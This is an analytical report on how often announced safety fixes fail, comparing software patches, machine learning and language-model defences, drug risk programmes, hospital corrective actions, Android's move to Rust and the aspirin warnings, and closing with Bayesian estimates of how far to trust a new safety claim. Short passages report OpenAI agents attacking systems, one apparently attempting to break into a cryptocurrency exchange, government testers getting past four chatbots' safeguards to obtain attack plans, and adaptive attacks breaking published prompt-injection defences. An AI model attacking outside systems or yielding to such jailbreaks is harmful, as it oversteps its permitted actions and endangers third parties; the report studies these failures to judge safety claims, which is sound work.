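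Kahn's conclusion that the August improvements were insufficient is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether any of OpenAI's statements were false. If the new controls already covered this test, they did not do what OpenAI said it had designed them to do. If OpenAI had not yet extended them that far, its description was accurate and the fix was unfinished. Either way, the same kind of harm was still possible by another route, so the case belongs in a count of failed fixes as an incomplete one, but it may not belong in a count of false claims.

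The September incident also appears to have been far smaller than the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents. That is consistent with improved safeguards, though two incidents are too few to show a trend. Kahn notes that the extent of the lapse was uncertain. Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

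The second pause ended on October 1. By resuming work, OpenAI implied it had met its own conditions, but outsiders cannot easily check that because they have no access to the systems. On November 18 OpenAI published a longer account of its safeguards, which EconoTimes covered in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company said it now monitored its models in most internal and external uses and acknowledged that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

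### No register of claims and few planned retests

These cases cannot give a failure rate, because nobody keeps a list of the safety fixes that AI companies have announced. Public databases of AI incidents collect reports of harm, but not what the company had promised beforehand. These four cases became well known because the claims were bold, the harm was severe or the company reported its own failure, so they are probably worse than average.

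The wording of a claim can be hard to recover. LexisNexis's promise sounded narrower in 2024 than in its earlier advertising, and Altman's was a few lines in a social media post. The products also change, so researchers may no longer be able to retest the October 2025 version of ChatGPT or the January 2026 version of Grok, though they can still download an old Linux patch or buy a used memory chip.

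Most of the checks also happened only once. The Stanford-led team registered its questions in advance, which protects against choosing convenient ones, but it had no arrangement to repeat the test when companies released new versions. Reuters tested Grok again after two weeks, and the second round was more informative. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and it released the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence*. The tests got past the safeguards of all four and obtained feasible plans for attacks from each, but they did not retest any particular fix.

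OpenAI's reporting framework could supply part of what is missing, since it commits the company to describing problems as it finds them. When introducing it, OpenAI said that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, welcomed the framework in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), but pointed out that the process "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI decides which incidents to investigate and publish, and it has not committed to letting anyone else test whether the corrections worked.

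## What the rates say when put side by side

Measured failure rates for safety fixes run from about 3 percent to 100 percent, partly because the fixes really differ and partly because researchers counted different things over different periods. The table below lists the main counts. Its machine learning rows cover the nearly complete set of nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the 13 that testers picked for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and the 12 that Nasr and colleagues picked.

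| Field | Counted as a failure | Out of | Share that failed | Follow-up | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source patches, Li and Paxson | Incomplete or regressive fix | 3,094 vulnerabilities | About 11% | To December 2016 | Too low: misses repairs that do not mention the first patch |
| Open-source patches, Woo and colleagues | Patch that needed another | 8,100 patches | 5.9% (3.0% for security reasons) | To about 2023 | Unclear: overlooks many failures but includes some tidying |
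| Open-source patches, Qi and colleagues | Incomplete or regressive fix | 25,113 vulnerabilities | At most 3.0% | To May 2025 | Too low: covers only patches listed in the database |
| Drug risk programmes | Programme that missed at least one goal | 49 programmes | 43% to 86% | One or more FDA reviews each | Too high as a measure of harm |
| DDR4 memory with Rowhammer protection | Module on which testers flipped bits | 42 modules, later 40 | 31%, later 100% | Tests in 2020 and 2021 | First figure too low: testers had weaker methods |
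| Image defences, 2018 | Defence broken or weakened | 9 defences | 78% | One retest | Small: nearly complete set from one conference |
| Image defences, 2020 | Defence broken | 13 defences | 100% | One retest | Too high: testers chose them |
| Language model defences, 2025 | Defence broken | 12 defences | 100% | One retest | Too high: testers chose them |
| Zero-day attacks, 2022 | Attack on a variant of a reported flaw | 41 zero-days | 41% of attacks | One year | Not a failure rate for fixes |

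The rate for drug programmes is a range because FDA reviewers could not or did not judge 21 of them. The share that fell short is 43 percent if all 21 met their goals and 86 percent if none did.

### Three counts of the same kind of fix

The three patch studies disagree more than they appear to in the table. Li and Paxson excluded same-day corrections and found that 7 percent of fixes were incomplete. Excluding those corrections from Qi and colleagues' data lowers their rate to about 1 percent.

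Much of that gap probably comes from Qi and colleagues' reliance on database records. Woo and colleagues found the need for a second patch disclosed in public records for only 15 percent of the pairs their program discovered, but they had already set aside 236 pairs that were documented in those records. Including those pairs raises the disclosed share to about 41 percent. If the records capture that share of all failures, a recorded rate of 1 percent implies a true rate of about 2.5 percent. Using the 15 percent figure instead would give a rate between 6 and 7 percent, which is too high because it leaves out the 236 pairs.

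The figures from Woo and colleagues also need a correction, because their program's pattern matched 72 percent of the known pairs. If it matches the same share of unknown pairs, the 5.9 percent rises to about 8 percent, and the 3 percent tied to security rises to about 4 percent.

Changes in how vulnerabilities are numbered can also hide failed fixes. Among vulnerabilities numbered after 2020, Qi and colleagues found none whose first patch had introduced a new vulnerability. Developers probably still make that mistake, but around the same time the CVE Program put more emphasis on its principles for assigning new numbers, so the new vulnerabilities probably now appear as separate entries.

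The number of failed security fixes found in the Linux kernel depends heavily on the method. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* searched 17 databases and mailing lists for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect" and found 26 failed fixes. Woo and colleagues compared code and found 152 kernel patches that developers later reworked, not counting those already acknowledged as incomplete. That is almost six times as many, though some of the 152 had nothing wrong with their security.

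A raw count of second patches would also make some projects look worse than they are. In Qi and colleagues' data, Linux had one fix with several patches for every 17.8 vulnerabilities, while the image-editing program ImageMagick had one for every 3.2. ImageMagick's developers maintain several versions at once and often patch each separately, so the difference does not mean their fixes are worse.

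None of the three counts includes flaws that nobody has noticed. Qi and colleagues tested whether seven programs that detect vulnerable code could tell an incomplete fix from a complete one, and none was right even half the time. They did not test large language models, whose training data might have included the answers.

### Seven percent of patches and 41 percent of attacks

Li and Paxson estimated that 7 percent of patches did not fully fix the flaw. Stone found that 41 percent of the zero-days used in attacks in 2022 were variants of flaws already reported. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of patches and the second is a share of zero-days.

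Suppose developers issue 1,000 patches, and 70 of them are incomplete. The same programs also contain 3,000 flaws that nobody has reported.

| Type of flaw | Attackers exploit it | Attackers do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole that an incomplete patch left open | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Flaw that nobody has reported | 15 | 2,985 | 3,000 |

The chance that a patch is incomplete is 70 in 1,000, or 7 percent. The chance that an attack came through an incomplete patch is 10 in 25, or 40 percent. The second figure is a *conditional probability* because it applies only to cases where an attack happened. Only 1 percent of the patches in the example led to an attack.

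The second figure is much higher because attackers in the example exploit one in seven of the leftover holes but only one in 200 of the unreported flaws. Attackers could plausibly prefer leftover holes, since they can learn where to look from a published patch. According to Stone, more than a fifth of the zero-days in 2022 were variants of ones that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

The share of attacks that come through incomplete patches can also change while the quality of patches stays the same. If attackers in the example had exploited 40 unreported flaws instead of 15, that share would have fallen from 40 to 20 percent. A drop in Google's figure would therefore be weak evidence that companies were writing better patches.

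The yearly numbers are also small. By mid-June 2022, Stone (2022) had counted at least 9 variants among 18 zero-days, or half. If the year's final count of 17 variants includes all nine, then 8 of the other 23 zero-days were variants, or 35 percent. If the year's 41 zero-days are treated as a random sample, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 26 to 58 percent.

### Twelve failures out of twelve

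Even if every defence in a small group fails, some similar defences might hold. If 78 percent of all defences were breakable and a tester picked 12 at random, the chance that all 12 would break would be 0.78 to the twelfth power, or about 5 percent. A lower share would make that result less likely. So if 12 out of 12 fail, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the true share is above about 78 percent. By the same method, the true share is above 79 percent if 13 out of 13 fail, but only above about 45 percent if 7 out of 9 fail.

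These limits assume random sampling, but the testers did not choose the defences at random. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covers only defences accepted at three leading conferences. When the testers expected two defences to fail in the same situations, they kept only one, so they chose with some idea of how the defences would fail.

The calculation also assumes that each defence is an independent test. The testers of the 13 image defences later found that some of the defences could fail in similar ways. Nasr and colleagues sorted their 12 defences into four types. If defences of the same type all fail or all hold, the result is closer to 4 out of 4, which implies only that the true share is above about 47 percent.

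Biased selection could distort the failure rate more than that. In an extreme case, a tester could pick the 12 weakest of a field's 60 defences and break them all, a failure rate of 100 percent, even if the other 48 were sound and the true rate was 20 percent. The 13 image defences had passed review at competitive conferences, and Nasr and colleagues describe their 12 as well known, so neither team seems to have chosen weak defences on purpose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing for language models, also describes remaining weakness under adaptive testing as the recurring observation across types of defence, but a survey of published retests inherits any bias in how the testers chose their targets.

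*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an exception, Progent, a defence that works outside the language model and limits which tools an agent may use. Attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. When the attacker adapted, the rate was 2.6 percent. The test used one weak model and one kind of adaptive attack. The testers did not try attacks that use only tools the agent is already allowed to use, which they wrote could still succeed. Including one defence that survived would make the count 12 failures out of 13, and would reduce the lower bound on the true share of failures from about 78 percent to about 68.

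### How long researchers waited

An early count misses fixes that will later prove bad. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 fixes are bad, a true failure rate of 8 percent, and that people discover half of the remaining bad ones every six months. After three months they know of about 23, so the measured failure rate is 2.3 percent. It rises to 4 percent after six months, 6 percent after a year and 7.5 percent after two years.

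Six months is a realistic figure for some software, since it is close to Li and Paxson's median delay for incomplete fixes. Developers usually corrected the Linux kernel's failed fixes after 50 to 200 days, but a spelling error in one fix went unnoticed for 1,564 days. Woo and colleagues found a shorter median delay of 64 days, but the mean was 168 days because a minority took much longer. Nearly a third of the corrections came more than 100 days after the first patch.

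Among the incomplete fixes for which Qi and colleagues give the delay, developers had corrected 93 percent within 30 days. But the database is most likely to miss late corrections, so the short delays may reflect how the database works more than how quickly people discover bad fixes. A month may therefore not be long enough to tell whether a fix worked.

These delays cover only failures that somebody found. Li and Paxson estimate that a third of security flaws had been in the code for more than three years before developers fixed them. A flaw left by a bad patch could go unnoticed for just as long.

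For defences against attackers, testers' effort matters more than elapsed time. The failure rate for protected DDR4 memory rose from 31 to 100 percent in under two years, mainly because researchers found a better way to attack it. If nobody had tried to break the protection, the memory makers' claim might have looked sound for the whole life of the product.

### Recalls, airworthiness directives and nuclear incidents

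Nobody appears to have published a study that follows every announced safety fix in another industry and counts how many failed. Some industries already collect much of the data such a study would need.

Car recalls are a good candidate for this comparison because each one has a number, a named defect and a stated remedy. For six quarters after a recall begins, carmakers report to NHTSA how many vehicles were repaired, scrapped, stolen, exported or impossible to trace. These reports do not show whether the fault came back.

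*Reworked Software Recalls*, a list on the unofficial website AutoSoftToday, includes 353 recalls covering 30.3 million vehicles and says the defects took several attempts to fix. But it numbers only 69 of the recalls as a second or later attempt, up to a fifth attempt to fix a cracked fuel injector in Ford vehicles. Ford accounts for 45 of the 69, and nine of those cover fewer than ten vehicles each, so a simple count gives them the same weight as a recall of half a million cars.

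The site does not give the total number of software recalls in the same period, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from its list. The 69 repeats would be about 10 percent of 700 recalls, but about 2 percent of 3,500.

Aviation may offer a better starting point. After the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, its staff use reports from aircraft operators to decide whether the required action will remove the unsafe condition. If it will not, the agency issues a new directive. A directive is no longer in effect once a new one supersedes it, according to the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. A researcher could divide the number of superseded directives by the number issued, but would first have to read each one, because a new directive may replace a temporary measure with a permanent one even if the temporary measure did not fail.

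Nuclear plants share incident reports through a system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). The NEA's *Recurring Events* discusses examples of incidents that happened again and ways to prevent them. To calculate a failure rate, a researcher would also need the plants' own records of what they had changed.

### Whether attackers and untestable causes explain the differences

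The failure rate may depend mainly on whether an adversary is looking for failures and whether developers can test the fix against the real cause of the problem. Sorting the evidence by these two conditions gives a rough test of this.

| | Developers can usually test against the cause | Developers usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary is looking for failures | Security patches: about 3% to 11% | Machine learning defences: 78% to 100% in the retests above |
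| No adversary | Ordinary bug fixes: 9% in one study, 15% to 25% in another | Drug risk programmes: 43% to 86% missed a goal |

The second condition fits the evidence better than the first. Failure rates are far higher in the right-hand column, with or without an adversary. In the left-hand column, ordinary bug fixes did no better than security patches, even though nobody was attacking them. One reason may be that customers who use a program every day find bad fixes without looking for them.

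Woo and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison, since attackers are interested in every kind of security flaw. Patches for cross-site scripting, which has well-known remedies, failed far less often than patches to C and C++ programs, where memory-management faults are harder to repair. That supports the idea that patches are more likely to work when the cause is well understood, although the programs also differed in other ways.

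Adversaries still matter, but how hard they try may matter more than whether they exist. Most security patches probably never face a skilled, determined attacker, while every defence in a laboratory retest does. If researchers attacked ordinary patches as persistently, the 3 to 11 percent figure would probably rise. The P2Patch tests suggest this, since a deliberate search defeated AI-written patches in 41 of 101 runs.

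People who injected Opana ER because they could no longer snort it were adapting to a safety measure, much as an attacker adapts to a computer defence. Drug programmes therefore do not always belong in the bottom row.

The high rates in the right-hand column also depend partly on what counts as failure. A drug programme with several goals failed if it missed one, and testers counted a machine learning defence as broken even if it still stopped some attacks. The sorting is also open to bias, because anyone who fills in the four boxes already knows the results. The proposal is a reasonable guide to which fixes deserve more suspicion, but it cannot predict the failure rate for a new kind of fix.

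### Ranges that the evidence supports

A defensible estimate is that 3 to 12 percent of routine security patches to open-source software prove incomplete or introduce a new fault within a few years. The lower end is Qi and colleagues' figure, and the upper end is slightly above Li and Paxson's to allow for failures they missed. Someone who needs a single number could use 7 percent. That figure should be lower for flaws with standard remedies and higher for code in C and C++.

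Between 43 and 86 percent of the 49 American drug risk management programmes in the 2013 audit missed at least one of their goals, though this range may not hold for later programmes. The share that failed to reduce harm is unknown.

Between half and nearly all newly published defences that rely on a machine learning model resisting attack would probably fail against a skilled tester who adapts to them. The best single estimate is the 78 percent from the 2018 conference, but it comes from nine defences for image classifiers. The evidence does not support applying this range to defences with a mathematical proof, which the 2018 retest left out, or to controls outside the model, such as Progent, which have had few adaptive tests.

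No one has measured how often AI developers' public safety claims prove wrong. Averaging the three ranges would not give that rate, because AI companies announce very different kinds of fixes. Fixing a bug in a chatbot's app is like a routine patch, while a claim that the chatbot now resists jailbreaks is much more like the claims made for defences that failed in laboratories.

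## Why some fixes failed and others held

Most of the failed fixes described so far went wrong in one of seven ways.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| The maker misdiagnosed the cause | AECL redesigned the Therac-25's microswitches, but software caused the later overdoses |
| The fix blocked only the reported example | Microsoft patched one Internet Explorer flaw, and attackers used close variants |
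| The maker missed a similar component | NASA removed the shuttle's bipod ramps but left most of a PAL ramp, which shed foam on the next flight |
| The fix existed only on paper | Records listed a support plate that investigators could not find on the Turkish Airlines DC-10 |
| People or attackers moved to another route | Some people who had misused OxyContin switched to heroin |
| The fix brought a new harm | Philips's glued silicone foam could come loose and block the air inlet of repaired ventilators |
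| The test measured something easier than the claim | Memory chips sold as free of Rowhammer passed the old attacks and failed new ones |

Opana ER fits two of these patterns, because some people switched from snorting the drug to injecting it, which was more dangerous. The 737 MAX fits none of them well, because the FAA's new instructions depended on what pilots could do in an emergency. Waymo's school bus update can't be classified until investigators determine what caused the later violations.

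Since the list comes from known failures, it should also be tested on cases that weren't used to make it. A 2022 FAA order told airlines to disconnect certain electrical connectors on Boeing 777s. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) replaced that order because the agency had found that the problem affected more connectors, which fits the pattern of a missed component. But the new order also cites a newly developed replacement that would make the earlier measures unnecessary, so the case is partly a planned upgrade.

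### The Linux kernel's 26 failed fixes

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* compares each of its 26 failed Linux fixes with the patch that later corrected it. In 11 cases, the first patch repaired only some of the faulty code. In the other 15, it either did not fix the fault or added a new one. The study traces these failures to three causes.

Some developers treated a symptom. In one case, the kernel crashed when it tried to use an address that pointed to nothing. The developer first tried to prevent that crash directly, but the proper repair was a lock, which keeps tasks from interfering with each other's data. In another case, a developer removed a built-in check, which let the program release the same memory twice.

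Other developers understood the fault but overlooked similar code. One patch fixed several file systems but not tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Another fix went into the main version of Linux but was missing from one release of Ubuntu, a widely used system based on Linux.

The remaining developers understood the problem but made a mistake in the fix. One added a check on the length of incoming data, but put it after a point where the program could exit that section of code, so the check did not always run. Another made the spelling error that went unnoticed for over four years. That developer cleared the wrong one of two variables with nearly identical names, and did not clear the one that could leak information.

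The study does not report how many of the 26 failures had each cause. Of the 16 it describes, 2 involved a misleading symptom, 4 an overlooked module and 10 a mistake in the repair. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the causes, so the proportions may not be typical. If they are, the most common reason for failure is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. The seven patterns cover such a mistake only when it creates a new harm.

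The researchers then searched for more cases of overlooked code. They used a program to compare the patches for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities, picked out those that made the same change in many places, and checked by hand for places the developers had missed. They found two:

- A 2017 patch changed how the kernel laid out memory on 12 families of processor. In 2018 developers added support for another family, NDS32, by reusing existing code, and did not carry the correction over.
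- A patch for television tuner software corrected a limit on message length in several drivers, the programs that run particular devices. Other drivers still had a wrong limit or none. Maintainers later added the missing checks without requesting a new catalogue number, so a count based on catalogue entries would not find this failure.

A fix can be complete when developers release it and become incomplete later, when someone builds on old code, as happened in the NDS32 case. Two discoveries among 1,615 vulnerabilities are not a failure rate, because the method can find only one kind of mistake.

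### Weak and strong corrective actions in hospitals

After a serious incident, hospital investigators recommend actions to prevent another. Researchers often grade these actions as strong, medium or weak, using a scale developed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). A strong action works without relying on staff to remember it, such as a computer form that refuses certain changes unless a senior doctor approves them. A medium action, such as a checklist, helps staff but still depends on them. Training, reminders and warning labels are weak actions.

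*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded recommendations from all 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) graded a sample of recommendations from three Australian states.

| Place | Investigations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2016 to 2018 | 214 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
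| Australia, 2022 and 2023 | 300 | 6% | 51% | 43% |

Training and education made up 61 percent of the recommendations in Hong Kong and 16 percent in Australia, which accounts for much of the difference. Even in Australia, only one investigation in five proposed any strong action. In 32 of the 300 investigations, the investigators named only contributing factors that concerned the people involved. That resembles the Linux developers' mistake of treating a symptom, because a nurse's slip is often the last in a series of causes.

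A better investigation method may not be enough to change this. England's National Health Service has replaced its old approach with one that looks for faults in the whole system. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health organisation. The new reports involved patients and families more, but most of their recommendations still fell into the least effective category. None of the roughly 135 actions they proposed would change the physical environment.

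The grades are predictions, so the percentages do not show how many of these actions failed. The best evidence for the scale comes from other workplaces. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering changes reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when nobody had to decide whether to use them, and that training alone was ineffective. Only about a third of the studies were high quality, and the review's search ended in 2015.

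Evidence from hospitals is thinner. None of the studies in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of local investigations, had full data on whether incidents happened again. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) question how easily hospitals can adopt industry's ranking of safety measures.

*The 'Double Helix' model of quality monitoring* reports that at one medical laboratory, about 14 percent of the problems found by its own assessors came back, as did 26 percent of those found by outsiders. The laboratory had blamed negligence or poor training for 11 of the 16 recurring problems. To show that blaming these causes leads to worse fixes, one would also need to know how often the laboratory blamed them for problems that stayed fixed.

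The VA took a strong action in November 2007, when it required its hospitals to inspect psychiatric wards every three months for physical hazards that suicidal patients could use, and to deal with any they found. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts, Shiner and colleagues, 2016) found that suicides on the wards fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions, and that the improvement lasted for the seven years studied.

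The numbers are small, with 24 deaths in the eight years before the change and 5 in the eight years after. The rate had already dropped from 6.1 in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007, before the programme began, so some of the later decline might have happened anyway. Watts and colleagues could not rule out that some patients died after discharge instead. That would be another case of harm moving elsewhere, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

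### Memory flaws in Android

Google's Android phone software long had *memory safety* flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Such flaws are common in C and C++, the languages whose patches failed unusually often in the study by Woo and colleagues. Google kept patching the flaws but also began writing more new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Rust's compiler, which must process a program before it can run, rejects most code that could misuse memory.

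Google did not rewrite all the old code. Privacy Guides' *Google* (2025) explains that old code tends to have far fewer vulnerabilities than new code, so changing the language of new code does the most good.

Memory flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's own account, puts the share still above 70 percent in 2021 and below 20 percent in 2025. The Hacker News article *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%* reports that it had fallen to 24 percent by 2024.

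The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so their share did not fall only because other flaws had multiplied. Dividing those counts by the shares suggests that Android's total fell from about 290 vulnerabilities to about 210 or fewer.

Google's claims about Rust were more careful than many claims that failed. In December 2022, Google wrote that nobody had yet found a memory flaw in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust, and that it did not expect the number to "stay zero forever" (Google, 2022). By November 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and had nearly shipped one memory flaw, which Google fixed before any public release. A separate safeguard in Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw.

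One flaw in 5 million lines of Rust is 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's older C and C++ code. Because this rate is based on a single flaw, the true rate for Rust could be around 1 per million, which would still be a thousandth of the older rate. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, since researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. Google also uses other protections, which may account for some of the decline.

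### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome damages the brain and liver, usually in children recovering from influenza or chickenpox. Several studies linked the syndrome to aspirin, and in 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) began warning doctors and parents not to give the drug to children with those infections. The surgeon general issued a warning in 1982, and aspirin packages had to carry one from 1986.

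*Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) is the source of most of the case counts below. The 1984 figure is an early count from the CDC's *Reye Syndrome*.

| Year | Reported US cases |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 555 |
| 1984 | 190 |
| 1985 and 1986 | Just under 100 a year on average |
| 1987 to 1993 | At most 36 a year |
| 1994 to 1997 | At most 2 a year |

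Cases of Reye's syndrome had fallen by about two-thirds before the warning label on aspirin became compulsory, so the label cannot explain the early decline, but the publicity and earlier warnings might. Other studies found that parents gave children less aspirin after the warnings, and reported cases also fell in Britain and Ireland after a warning there in 1986.

Some researchers doubt that aspirin was the main cause of Reye's syndrome. *Whatever happened to Reye's syndrome?* (1999) points out that in the 1980s doctors discovered several metabolic disorders that could look exactly like the syndrome. If many of the earlier patients had one of those disorders, better diagnosis would have reduced the count even if parents had kept giving children aspirin. BMJ Best Practice, a medical reference work, lists earlier over-diagnosis, better metabolic tests and less influenza as possible reasons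 for the decline, alongside reduced aspirin use. Measuring the decline from 1980, the peak year, also makes it look steeper.

Better diagnosis probably does not explain the whole decline in Reye's syndrome. According to Belay and colleagues, most of the inherited disorders that resemble it become evident before the age of three, but more than half of the patients reported from 1981 to 1997 were between 5 and 14. Among patients whose blood was tested, the share with detectable aspirin-type drugs also fell, from 84 percent before 1987 to 67 percent afterwards, as one would expect if the warnings had prevented some aspirin-related cases.

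Weaker reporting does not explain the fall either. Before the warnings, about 10 children in a million developed the syndrome each year. *Epidemiology of Reye's syndrome, United States, 1991-1994* compared the CDC's reports with hospital admissions and put the later rate at between 0.2 and 1.1 per million. Even at the higher figure, the rate fell by almost 90 percent.

The biological cause of Reye's syndrome is still unknown, according to *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU*, a 2026 review that accepts the association with aspirin. *Potential alternatives in treatment of kawasaki disease*, also from 2026, treats the warnings as a major reason the syndrome remains so rare. That is the most likely explanation, though exactly how much of the decline the warnings caused is uncertain.

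### What separates the two groups

The more durable fixes usually removed the source of the danger or blocked access to it. Rust prevents a whole class of software flaws, and the VA's inspections removed hazards from wards. NASA eventually removed the PAL ramps instead of trying again to make their foam stick. The output filter and Progent held in laboratory tests, and both limited what a language model could reveal or do without relying on the model to resist an attack.

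The aspirin warnings belong to the weakest category on the hospital scale, yet they probably prevented hundreds of cases of Reye's syndrome. Parents had an easy alternative, and *The Disappearance of Reye's Syndrome* attributes the decline partly to growing use of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for fevers. As with OxyContin, people switched to a substitute, but acetaminophen was a safer one.

Physical changes to a product were not enough without a correct diagnosis and a check on what else they changed. AECL changed its switch logic, Purdue made its tablet harder, and Philips replaced its foam. Hospital researchers would probably grade such changes as strong. But AECL had misidentified the cause, Purdue's tablet left the demand for opioids in place, and Philips's ventilator repair added a fault.

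Such comparisons are weak evidence because they involve so few cases. If half of all fixes have some feature that doesn't affect whether they work, the chance that three successful fixes all have it is one in eight. Someone who looked at 20 such features, all independent, would expect to find two or three that all three successes shared. The failures and successes here also come from different fields, and their outcomes were known before anyone looked for patterns.

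The successful fixes all addressed problems that had been measured beforehand. The CDC had counted Reye's cases continuously since 1976, and the VA and Google also had figures from before their changes. These earlier figures may explain why the successes could be shown more than why the fixes worked. Other fixes may have worked just as well without anyone being able to show it.

### Deadlines, liability and sales

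Incentives may explain why organisations choose weak fixes or announce them too early, but many failures can be explained without them. For example, a Linux developer gains little from a patch that only looks complete, and AECL's engineers tried to reproduce the Hamilton fault but couldn't.

Deadlines favour quick changes. Hong Kong's hospitals must submit their reports within eight weeks, and the old English rules allowed 60 working days for serious, complex cases. Hospitals can schedule a training session in that time more easily than they can redesign equipment. Kwok and colleagues suggest that recommendations are weak partly because large changes are complicated to make and investigators lack training and expertise. Neither their study nor the Australian one tested whether a longer deadline would produce stronger actions.

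Money can limit what investigators propose. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which managers struggled to endorse recommendations because of tight budgets, and investigators doubted that anyone would carry them out. An investigator in that position may reasonably propose a modest change because a better one won't happen.

A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to repair a fault thoroughly, but also a reason not to admit that its first repair failed. None of the cases here shows which effect is stronger. Legal rules do affect what outsiders can check. Bowditch and colleagues, for example, had to leave out some Queensland investigations because they were legally protected.

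The evidence on sales is clearest for OxyContin, because the guilty plea covered how employees had promoted it. The harder tablet also brought protection from cheaper copies, but this is weaker evidence. A useful safety measure can also be profitable, so the protection does not show that Purdue doubted the tablet would work.

Android's commercial and safety incentives both favored Rust, a safer language than C++. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Developers in a hurry therefore had a reason to choose Rust, whereas a hospital that wants a stronger fix usually has to spend more and wait longer.

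## How much to believe a new safety claim, and how to check it

When a company announces a fix, a customer usually knows little more than how often similar fixes have failed. If the fix then runs for months without trouble, or an outsider tests it, the customer should change how much they believe the announcement. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule

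Start with the *prior*, the probability that the claim is true before the new evidence arrives. Multiply it by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. Then divide by the total chance of seeing the evidence, whether the claim is true or false. The result is the *posterior*, the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

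P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". Evidence changes the answer only if it is more likely under one possibility than the other. A heater company's photograph of its new seal is almost no evidence that the seal works, because the company could take the same photograph of a seal that leaks.

### A patch that nobody has complained about

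By Li and Paxson's count, a security patch for an open-source program has a 7 percent chance of being incomplete. We assume that incomplete patches come to light at a constant rate, half of them within 181.5 days, the median delay in the same study. The share still undiscovered after t days is then ½ to the power t/181.5. We also assume that a sound patch never causes a false alarm.

Out of 1,000 such patches, 930 are sound and 70 are incomplete. After 30 days, about 62 of the 70 are still undiscovered. At that point about 992 patches have no known problem, and about 62 of them (6%) are incomplete.

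| Time without a reported problem | Incomplete patches still undiscovered | Chance that a given patch is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 7.0% |
| 30 days | 62 | 6.3% |
| 181.5 days | 35 | 3.6% |
| 1 year | 17 | 1.8% |
| 2 years | 4 | 0.5% |

A quiet month should barely change anyone's mind, while a quiet year cuts the risk by almost three-quarters.

These assumptions favor the patch. Li and Paxson could measure a delay only when someone eventually corrected the fault. If half of all incomplete patches were never discovered, a year of silence would lower the chance that the patch is incomplete only to 4.5 percent, and no amount of waiting would bring it below about 3.6 percent. Silence is also weaker evidence if few people use the program or nobody is examining it.

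The constant rate is also a simplification, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from the testing of a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A patch that has gone a year without a known failure may still contain one of these rarely triggered faults, so the table probably makes long periods without failures look more reassuring than they are.

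### A defence that passed its test

Now suppose a new defence for a language model has a 10 percent chance of holding against a skilled attacker. Suppose also that a sound defence passes any reasonable test 95 percent of the time, and fails the other 5 percent because of mistakes in the testing. A broken defence passes a static test, which uses a fixed list of known attacks, 80 percent of the time. These pass rates are invented, but 80 percent looks plausible or even low given the laboratory retests, because most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their developers' own tests.

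If the defence passes the static test, the chance that it is sound becomes:

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 / 0.815, or about 12 percent

The customer has learned very little from this test, because most broken defences would also have passed it. If the tester instead adapts the attacks to the defence, and only 10 percent of broken defences survive, the same calculation puts the chance that a surviving defence works at 0.095 / 0.185, or about 51 percent.

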